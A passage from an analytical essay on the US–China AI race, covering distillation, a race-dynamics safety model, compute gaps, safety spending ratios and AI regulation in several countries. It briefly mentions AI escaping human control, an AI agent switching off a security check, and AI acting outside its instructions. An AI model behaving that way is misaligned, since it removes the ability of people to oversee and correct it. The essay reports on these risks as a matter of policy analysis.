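Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers, and calls this industrial espionage. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in November that, in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

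On that account, the Chinese side defends distillation as legitimate and does not deny that it happens. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Anthropic wants legislation to clarify that what it calls distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

People also disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies weaken their country's lead by selling access to their best models, because rivals could train on any answer they sell.

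A different difficulty is how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, as Bauschard asks. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why this matters. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader, who is ahead by Δ, chooses a safety level of s.

1. The rival can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory.
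2. If the rival accepts defeat, the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is enmity.
3. The rival accepts defeat as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to Δ/e.

A bigger lead therefore allows more safety, as Amodei hopes, but more enmity allows less. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. If export controls increased the lead to 0.3 but doubled enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.3.

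Nobody has measured how much hostility the controls cause. After Amodei's September essay, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported objections to the restrictions he proposed, but Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and not a neutral source on Chinese opinion. Anthropic expects a large American lead to help because it would give Washington leverage in safety talks.

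### Would the leader slow down?

Trump treats the American lead as something to protect. He told reporters that he wanted to "keep it that way", and on 22 September he rejected "globalist" control of AI and said that the United States would go on racing, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026). In its paper of May 2026, Anthropic hoped for a future in which American models were 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead was still growing. Anthropic said that this would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but the paper also contained no promise to slow down, and the lead would not keep growing if American developers were using it to do so.

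Amodei's September essay partly filled the gap, but critics still question his motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and a critique published by Fudan University in Shanghai looks for the commercial and political interests behind the company's policy proposals. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says the evaluators inside the company would verify that it keeps its safety commitments, so this check wouldn't depend on trusting him. Sacks questions the independence of METR, one of the organisations Amodei suggests for the job.

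Those ahead in AI have held back in a few cases. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before any wider release so they could fix their software first, and it has since delayed training its next model. The US government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump cites his administration's restraint of the company as proof that he is a sufficient guardrail. But he was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the ban is weak evidence that his government would slow down a company it liked.

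Even a company that sincerely wants to give up some of the national lead for safety can't do so alone. If Anthropic waits three months, OpenAI or Google can move ahead of it, and American AI as a whole may advance almost as fast as before. Amodei therefore wants American developers to slow down together, with government support where the law prevents this, but Sacks calls that arrangement a cartel.

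## The case that the race is misdescribed

Trump, Sacks and Amodei disagree about rules for AI, but all three describe the United States and China as competing for the same prize. Critics of that description say that the two countries want different things from AI, that talk of a race creates the hostility it is supposed to describe, and that the United States is further ahead than people who warn about China suggest. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. If the critics are right that nobody can win outright, a country loses much less by coming second, and governments have less reason to give up safeguards to avoid it.

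### What each country is trying to do

China's main AI policy, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), sets targets for the use of AI. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for AI to be used in six fields, including industry, public services and government. Because the penetration target combines devices and agents, strong sales of AI phones might bring China much closer to meeting it.

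AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A serious government effort to build AGI would probably require pooling the country's scarce chips in one project, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do so.

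American money goes mainly into the most capable models and the data centres behind them. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. On average, each of the four American companies would therefore spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

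Chan thinks China is running "several different AI races". Its companies try to make models cheaper to run, for instance by using only part of the model for each word. They let anyone download their models, which has won them users abroad, including Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. They also put AI into machines, and the robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

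Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has argued for years that adoption matters more than invention. In an interview with The Wire China, he divided technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its spread among users). He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that a country's capacity for diffusion can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity for innovation, because the path from a new technology to higher productivity is long and uncertain.

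Suppose the newest model raises the output of any firm that uses it by 10%, and a year-old model raises it by 8%. If all firms are the same size, a country with the newest model in 20% of its firms gains 2% in output, while a country with the older model in 60% of its firms gains 4.8%.

Ding finds in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is weak at putting AI to wide use, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills, so China isn't necessarily winning. AI Plus may be an attempt to fix that weakness. Ding still sees a contest between the two countries. In the interview *China vs. USA*, which the South China Morning Post first published, he predicts a "diffusion marathon" (*China vs. USA*, 2026) that will decide the winner over decades.

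Ding's argument relies on the history of technologies such as electricity. People who expect AI to design better versions of itself, which electricity could not do, have a reason to reject his conclusion even if they accept his history.

The contrast between the two countries is also less clear than it looks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Both men care a great deal about adoption. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and use partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage ended, Chinese companies might spend much more on frontier AI.

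A contest over adoption can still put pressure on safeguards. A hospital manager who has to introduce AI agents by 2027 has a reason to skip testing whether they work for that hospital's patients, but not to rush out a model that could help someone build a weapon.

### What talk of a race does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of global leadership. But they warned about corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to collaborate.

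Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. A Transformer article that draws on a paper he co-wrote quotes him as calling the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", dangerous partly because it could come true.

Talk of a race could make each side expect the worst of the other. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, China adopts fewer safeguards, and Americans can cite this as proof that China is reckless. The remark comes from one unnamed person, so it shows how this process might work but isn't evidence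 of how often it happens.

The evidence about chips is firmer. According to Chan, American export restrictions under Trump and then Biden caused Chinese leaders to speed up their long-standing drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency, with a programme he compares to the Manhattan Project. But kinder language from Washington would have done little to reassure Beijing while the restrictions stayed in place.

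Race talk also gives companies an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses what it terms the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a state should keep rules to a minimum because outrunning its adversary matters most. Transformer gives several American examples:

- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
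- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the White House plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules on training data.

As early as 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

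These cases show that companies used the argument, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but California passed its law on safety protocols and incident reports a year later, when talk of a race was louder. Senior Biden officials privately told reporters that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, but Biden still regulated AI through the executive order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

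Chinese critics make a similar case about American policy. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that fear of China catching up is pushing safety and long-term risks aside in Washington, and that a winner-takes-all approach will make common rules harder to agree. The article appeared in September 2026, just after House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and that losing the American edge over China would be a "national security threat". Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's call to preserve the American lead by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

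Chen writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and none of the experts in the article finds fault with China. Their criticism also serves Beijing's interest in ending the chip controls, since Xin objects to using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages". The article is good evidence of the official Chinese position but weaker evidence of what Chinese specialists think in private. However, Johnson's remarks support Xin's point about Washington regardless of which outlet publishes them.

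Some Chinese writers enjoy the contest as much as people in Silicon Valley do. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro after American models had dominated the rankings for two months. The commentator 佘 (2026) wrote "China is back" in response, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

### How far ahead the United States is

Whether the contest is close depends on what one counts. For the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

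1. Satellite images show the cooling equipment on the roofs, and its size indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI chips, and three of them appear to be running.
2. From Huawei's chip sales and the dates when the buildings began work, Cottier and Bye inferred that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
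3. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The whole site therefore equals about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has roughly 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would have about 12% if the top of the range were correct. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

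Two sites can't represent two countries, but national estimates also show a large gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one and says it is widening. But counting only data centres inside China misses the compute its companies rent elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s for 2026, or about 12 Horingers.

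The gap looks far smaller when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models that anyone can download with proprietary ones. For each downloadable model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same test score. On 3 December, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

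The figure of 93 days is uncertain because it depends on the dates and benchmarks used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better downloadable model appears. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October. Counting from that date, the lag was 52 days. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Wang believes the leading American developers are six to nine months ahead.

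Raschka's method could overstate or understate the American lead. It leaves out proprietary Chinese models, which may be better than Kimi. It also leaves out unreleased American models, which he notes may have reached the same scores earlier. American companies may therefore be further ahead in what they can build than in what they sell.

The United States could have nine times as much compute as China and still have models only three months ahead, because training one frontier model takes only part of a country's compute. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute, China has 10, and a frontier model takes 5 to train. If each country trains one, the United States has 85 units left to run its model and China has 5. The two models are equally good, but Americans can use theirs 17 times as much. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly predicted that Chinese models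 would catch up but that the United States would keep an economic advantage because it owned far more chips.

American compute is also split among companies that compete with one another. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

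Finally, following is easier than leading. Chan attributes Chinese developers' progress partly to their own innovations, which American colleagues recognise as genuine, and partly to distillation, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

The critics are therefore right about chips, but the best publicly available American and Chinese models are close in capability. This complicates the critics' case, because running AI throughout an economy takes a great deal of compute, so the American advantage is largest in the contest China says it cares about most. The gap between models matters most for a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software and turning them into an attack, and a country with a ninth of the compute could still have that capability within months of the leader.

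### Whether a race needs two willing runners

Chinese leaders do talk about leading in AI. Their 2017 plan aimed for leadership by 2030 in both building and using it. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of that plan. AI Plus says that China will "take the lead" in combining AI with the policy's six fields, and a later policy on manufacturing calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The documents support the claim that Beijing has not made AGI its goal, but not the broader claim that it doesn't mind coming second.

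Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although they have far less money than their American rivals. When Moonshot released an earlier model in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. A government that never set out to build AGI could still find that a company on its territory had built it, and then decide that it wanted the advantage.

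The hardest reply for the critics to answer is that governments can start a race just by believing they are in one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concluded that no race to AGI was under way, but acknowledged that some people thought one had begun. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a mistaken expectation about rivals lowers safety as much as a correct one. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

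Ó hÉigeartaigh would agree, since he thinks this is how the fiction could become true. He and the people who want to race disagree about the remedy. If beliefs cause the danger, evidence of restraint should reduce it, and some has begun to appear. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases up to September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with independent tests of severe risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Beijing has announced plans for AI legislation, and Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed in general terms that joint guardrails are necessary.

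Thorbecke thinks the companies' new caution weakens the American argument that China makes it impossible for anyone to slow down. But an American official who is sure that China is racing can dismiss Tencent's report as public relations, and a Chinese official can likewise dismiss Amodei's proposal to slow down as a scheme to keep China behind.

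## How much governments spend on safety and require by law

Budgets and laws are harder to dismiss as evidence than a company's safety report. The governments of the United States, Britain and Canada all plan to spend far more on building and using AI than on testing it or studying its risks, though the size of the gap depends on what one counts. A government can also protect people through laws that cost it very little, and the European Union and China have imposed more duties on AI developers than the American federal government.

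### What the United States spends

The main federal body for testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that CAISI's budget is $11.0 million. The administration wants to raise it to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, even though it would cut funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by about 14%.

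The centre has support in both parties. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft bill from a Democrat and a Republican would authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

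Only part of the $28.0 million would pay for safeguards. NIST says the increase would help American AI spread abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also pay for testing whether commercial models create cyber, chemical or biological threats, and for analysing China's best models. NIST doesn't say how it would divide the money among these tasks.

The armed forces have much larger plans. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, most of it data centres and chips. It also requests $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $0.5 billion for the projects in the department's January strategy. Drones and defences against them would receive another $53.6 billion. The Pentagon group that develops autonomous weapons would get $54.6 billion, about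 240 times the $225.9 million it had in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

Congress may never provide the money requested for autonomous weapons. Only $1 billion of it is in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. The rest is in a $350 billion package that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority (DefenseScoop, 2026). Funding for the testing centre is also uncertain, because Congress has not settled the 2027 budget and the temporary funding law expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

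Signed contracts are firmer evidence. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a full potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of that potential value, and the health department was second with $138 million. Searching descriptions for "AI" can't distinguish a contract to build a targeting system from a contract to test one, so these figures show who is buying AI but not how much they spend on safeguards.

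Scientific research is the other large item. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme to give researchers the data, computing and AI tools to make discoveries faster. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the 2026 budget request for AI research across all agencies at $2.8 billion.

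Within that total, the request for programmes devoted mainly to AI was $1.83 billion, 22% less than the estimate for 2025. NIST's part rose slightly, from $47.1 million to $47.8 million, while the National Science Foundation's fell by a quarter. The administration again seeks a sharp cut in federal research in its 2027 budget, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. If safety research loses money in these cuts, so will a great deal of research that would help the United States lead in building AI.

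### One ratio counted five ways

A simple comparison for 2027 sets the Pentagon's AI request against the testing centre's.

1. The Pentagon's three AI items come to $46.0 billion + $2.4 billion + $0.5 billion = $48.9 billion.
2. The testing centre's request is $28.0 million, or $0.028 billion.
3. Dividing one by the other gives about 1,750, so the administration wants to spend $1,750 on military AI for every dollar it spends on the centre.

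Including the drones would make the figure more alarming, while counting export controls as a safeguard, as Amodei's supporters do, would make it less so. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls. Comparing only research spending, without military procurement, also changes the figure. The safeguards in that comparison could be CAISI alone or all of NIST's AI research and measurement, for which Congress provided $55 million in 2026, according to a letter from House members (2026).

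| Spending on getting ahead | Spending on safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI and drones, $102.5 billion | CAISI, $28.0 million | 3,660 to 1 |
| Military AI, $48.9 billion | CAISI, $28.0 million | 1,750 to 1 |
| Military AI, $48.9 billion | CAISI and export controls, $442.2 million | 110 to 1 |
| Federal AI research, $2.8 billion | CAISI, $11.0 million | 255 to 1 |
| Federal AI research, $2.8 billion | All NIST's AI research and measurement, $55 million | 51 to 1 |

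The top three rows use proposals for 2027, and the bottom two use figures for 2026. If Congress rejects the reconciliation package, the top three will not reflect actual budgets. The bottom row is the fairest comparison of research with research, but its $2.8 billion includes work on AI security and evaluation at other agencies, which should be counted on the safety side of the ratio.

All five rows show a large imbalance, but the largest ratio is more than 70 times the smallest, so a single figure is of little use to a reader unless the writer says what it includes.

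Whether spending on safeguards rises or falls also depends on what counts as a safeguard. The same budget that would give CAISI another $17 million would take $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, MeriTalk reported. The agency already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. If its work counts as a safeguard against AI-assisted hacking, the budget would cut about 40 times as much from safeguards as it would add. The administration says the agency had been more concerned with censorship than with protecting critical systems, and that the cut will return it to its core mission.

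Even an exact ratio wouldn't prove neglect, because testing a model usually costs far less than building it. If a specialist costs $280,000 a year, including equipment, the $28.0 million would pay for 100 specialists. Whether 100 are enough depends on how many models need testing and how dangerous they are, not on the price of the Pentagon's data centres.

The centre seems to have too little money. The Associated Press called it "tiny" in November 2026 and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). More money would help it hire staff, but a lack of funds doesn't by itself explain why it stopped publishing, and more funding alone wouldn't make it start again.

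### What budgets leave out

Comparing private investment in AI with public spending on safety is a common but poor way to judge governments, and it makes the imbalance look enormous. The Stanford HAI figures given earlier cover 12 years of American public contracts and grants but only one year of private investment. The public money averaged $1.7 billion a year, and private investors put in about 168 times as much in 2025. Some of their money pays for safety teams inside the companies. European announcements also mix public and private money. Of the €200 billion that Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris, €150 billion was a pledge from private investors.

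Defence budgets can include safety work that isn't listed separately. An air force that buys an autonomous drone has to test whether it flies where it should, and the cost of those tests is usually part of the cost of the drone. The drone request also includes $14.4 billion for defending bases and other sites against hostile drones, and MeriTalk reported a separate $20.5 billion for military cyber capabilities. Both protect people from harmful uses of technology, but mainly from enemies rather than from American AI that goes wrong. It would be misleading to count either all or none of this spending as AI safety.

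Laws can make companies pay for safeguards, and that spending does not appear in public budgets. Suppose a law requires 20 developers to spend $5 million each on independent tests, and the government spends $2 million on officials to check the results. The country gets $100 million of testing, but the government's budget shows only $2 million. Judged by its budget alone, this government would look more negligent than one that spent $10 million on a laboratory and required nothing of companies.

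### Spending in Britain, Canada, the EU and China

Britain's main public funder of research will spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, its largest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The government's work on safety includes the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science and technology department. The institute tests leading models before release, advises ministers and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

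Its largest joint effort, the Alignment Project, has over £27 million for alignment research. The £1.6 billion is about 59 times as large. This ratio understates the gap in public spending because OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the fund and Microsoft and others are also contributing, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But it also leaves out the institute's own staff and testing, which are its main activities, and so overstates the gap. The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in 2023. The £1.6 billion is only 16 times that sum, although the two cover different periods.

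Canada's figures are easier to compare because it announced both kinds of spending together. Its federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI compute and C$50 million over the same period for a new AI safety institute, a ratio of 40 to 1. It also set aside C$5.1 million for an office to enforce a proposed AI law, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, leaving the planned office with no law to enforce.

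Other European governments are also spending faster. Stanford HAI found that Germany committed $206.6 million to AI contracts in 2024 (40% of its total since 2013) and Britain committed $454.4 million (28%). As with the American contracts, these totals don't separate spending on safeguards from other spending.

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models but also promotes European AI, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on enforcement. National authorities enforce many other parts of the Act at their own governments' expense, so an EU-wide figure would have to include their spending too.

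China's spending is the hardest to measure because much of the state's support reaches companies through investment funds that combine public and private money. Stanford HAI counted 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China in 2025, more than in any other country or region in the data, which gives some indication of the scale. China's nearest equivalent to the American and British testing bodies is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes. These members fund safety work from their own budgets, so comparing the association's funds with the cost of the supercomputers would greatly understate Chinese work on safety.

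### American law and the accord of September 2026

Congress is paying much more attention to AI. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Companies supplied 37% of them, up from 13%, and universities only 15%. But Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier AI, so most federal action has come from the president and his departments.

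In June 2026, Trump signed a weaker version of an executive order he had postponed in May. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

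The withdrawal is strong evidence against the claim that Washington leaves AI companies entirely alone. Few governments have taken a leading model off the market. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they don't specify which faults a developer must fix or which tests a model must pass. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If outsiders can't see the standards, they can't tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or because it disliked the company.

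The government has also used its power against a company that insisted on safeguards. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively ended its work across the federal government, according to Denford and colleagues. This would make other suppliers hesitate to write similar limits into their contracts.

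The testing centre now has closer ties to the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help run the centre. In November the Associated Press found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) noted concern about the centre's independence. Closer ties could give the centre's findings more influence over policy, but could also make it harder to publish an unwelcome finding about an American model.

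By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". It still contributes to safety work. In October the company Scale AI published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which it had developed through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The test should help government agencies judge how risky a model is.

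On the day of the renaming order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reported that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it could be embarrassed but not fined.

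The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called the accord only "a start". It could become the outline of a law, as voluntary standards in other industries have. It is weak at present because the companies it is meant to restrain decide how strictly to apply it. It also covers only the companies that signed.

### The dispute over state laws

American states have written many of the rules that Congress has not. Their legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and these address several different harms:

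- Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also bans advertising in the chats and the sharing of users' personal data.
- Texas prohibits AI systems that incite people to harm or that discriminate unlawfully.
- California, besides its law on safety protocols and incident reports, regulates companion chatbots and requires developers of generative AI to make the origin of its output traceable.

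Some state laws add safeguards, but Montana passed a "Right to Compute" act that limits how far its government can restrict the use of computing and AI.

Developers complain that they could face 50 sets of state rules, and Trump's supporters add that this would slow the United States in its contest with China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it from a spending bill on 1 July. In December Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

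An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the dispute returned to Congress. The draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre would also override some state laws, and Tech Jack Solutions reported sustained opposition to that part. Whether the bill would strengthen safeguards depends on what replaces the state rules. A well-funded centre can find a fault in a model, but the public may be no safer unless a law requires the developer to fix it.

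A good deal of American AI law therefore comes from the states. California matters most because so many leading developers are based there, and a safety duty in one state can change how a company builds a model for every customer. The federal campaign against state laws is some of the better evidence for the charge of neglect, because it would remove existing safeguards that cost the federal government nothing.

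### The European Union's duties and delays

The EU has the broadest AI law of the five. Besides the bans and the duties for general-purpose models described earlier, it has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that shows developers how to meet the law's requirements on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers who don't sign the code must still obey the law. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

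The EU has put off many of the Act's other duties, which concern what the law calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the results. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of changes to EU technology law, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

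Supporters of the delay point out that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready. A company can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough if nobody has decided how to measure accuracy. But the Commission also presented the package as a way to make European businesses more competitive, the motive critics of the AI race would expect. The delay means that a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will have less protection than under the original timetable.

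The delay doesn't affect the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU has therefore postponed rules on everyday harms, such as unfair hiring, but not those on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governments are usually criticized for nearly the opposite, regulating small, familiar harms while ignoring large, unfamiliar ones.

### China's controls on AI services

China regulates AI through narrow rules, some of which apply before a product reaches the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have registered hundreds of services.

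China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance in February 2024 on what an assessment involves. The developer collects at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and checks that the model refuses at least 95% of them. The developer also tests the model with questions it should answer, so that a chatbot that refuses everything can't pass.

The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. They also prohibit discrimination and protect personal data, intellectual property and children. The labelling rules, which regulators completed in March 2025, require visible marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden marks in the files. These labels help people recognise fakes, such as a video of a relative asking for money, and help officials trace material that the government dislikes.

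China's registration system for AI is stricter than anything in American federal law, and a company that ignores it can lose its right to offer the service. But a government can require a lot of testing and still neglect particular dangers. A model that refuses to discuss a banned subject may still help a hacker, and an AI agent can switch off a security check without breaking any rule about content.

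China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses the risk that people could lose control of AI. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for departing from it. China's binding rules are therefore strongest on the harms that most concern the Communist Party, several of which also concern ordinary users.

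### Britain's change of name

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American AI Safety Institute also dropped "safety" from its name that year, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

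Despite its new name, the British institute still tests models before release, and the Alignment Project deals directly with AI that acts outside its instructions. The institute's narrower remit covers threats such as biological weapons but leaves biased decisions to other regulators. Someone whom a benefits system treats unfairly may get help instead from equality and data protection laws that are older than modern AI.

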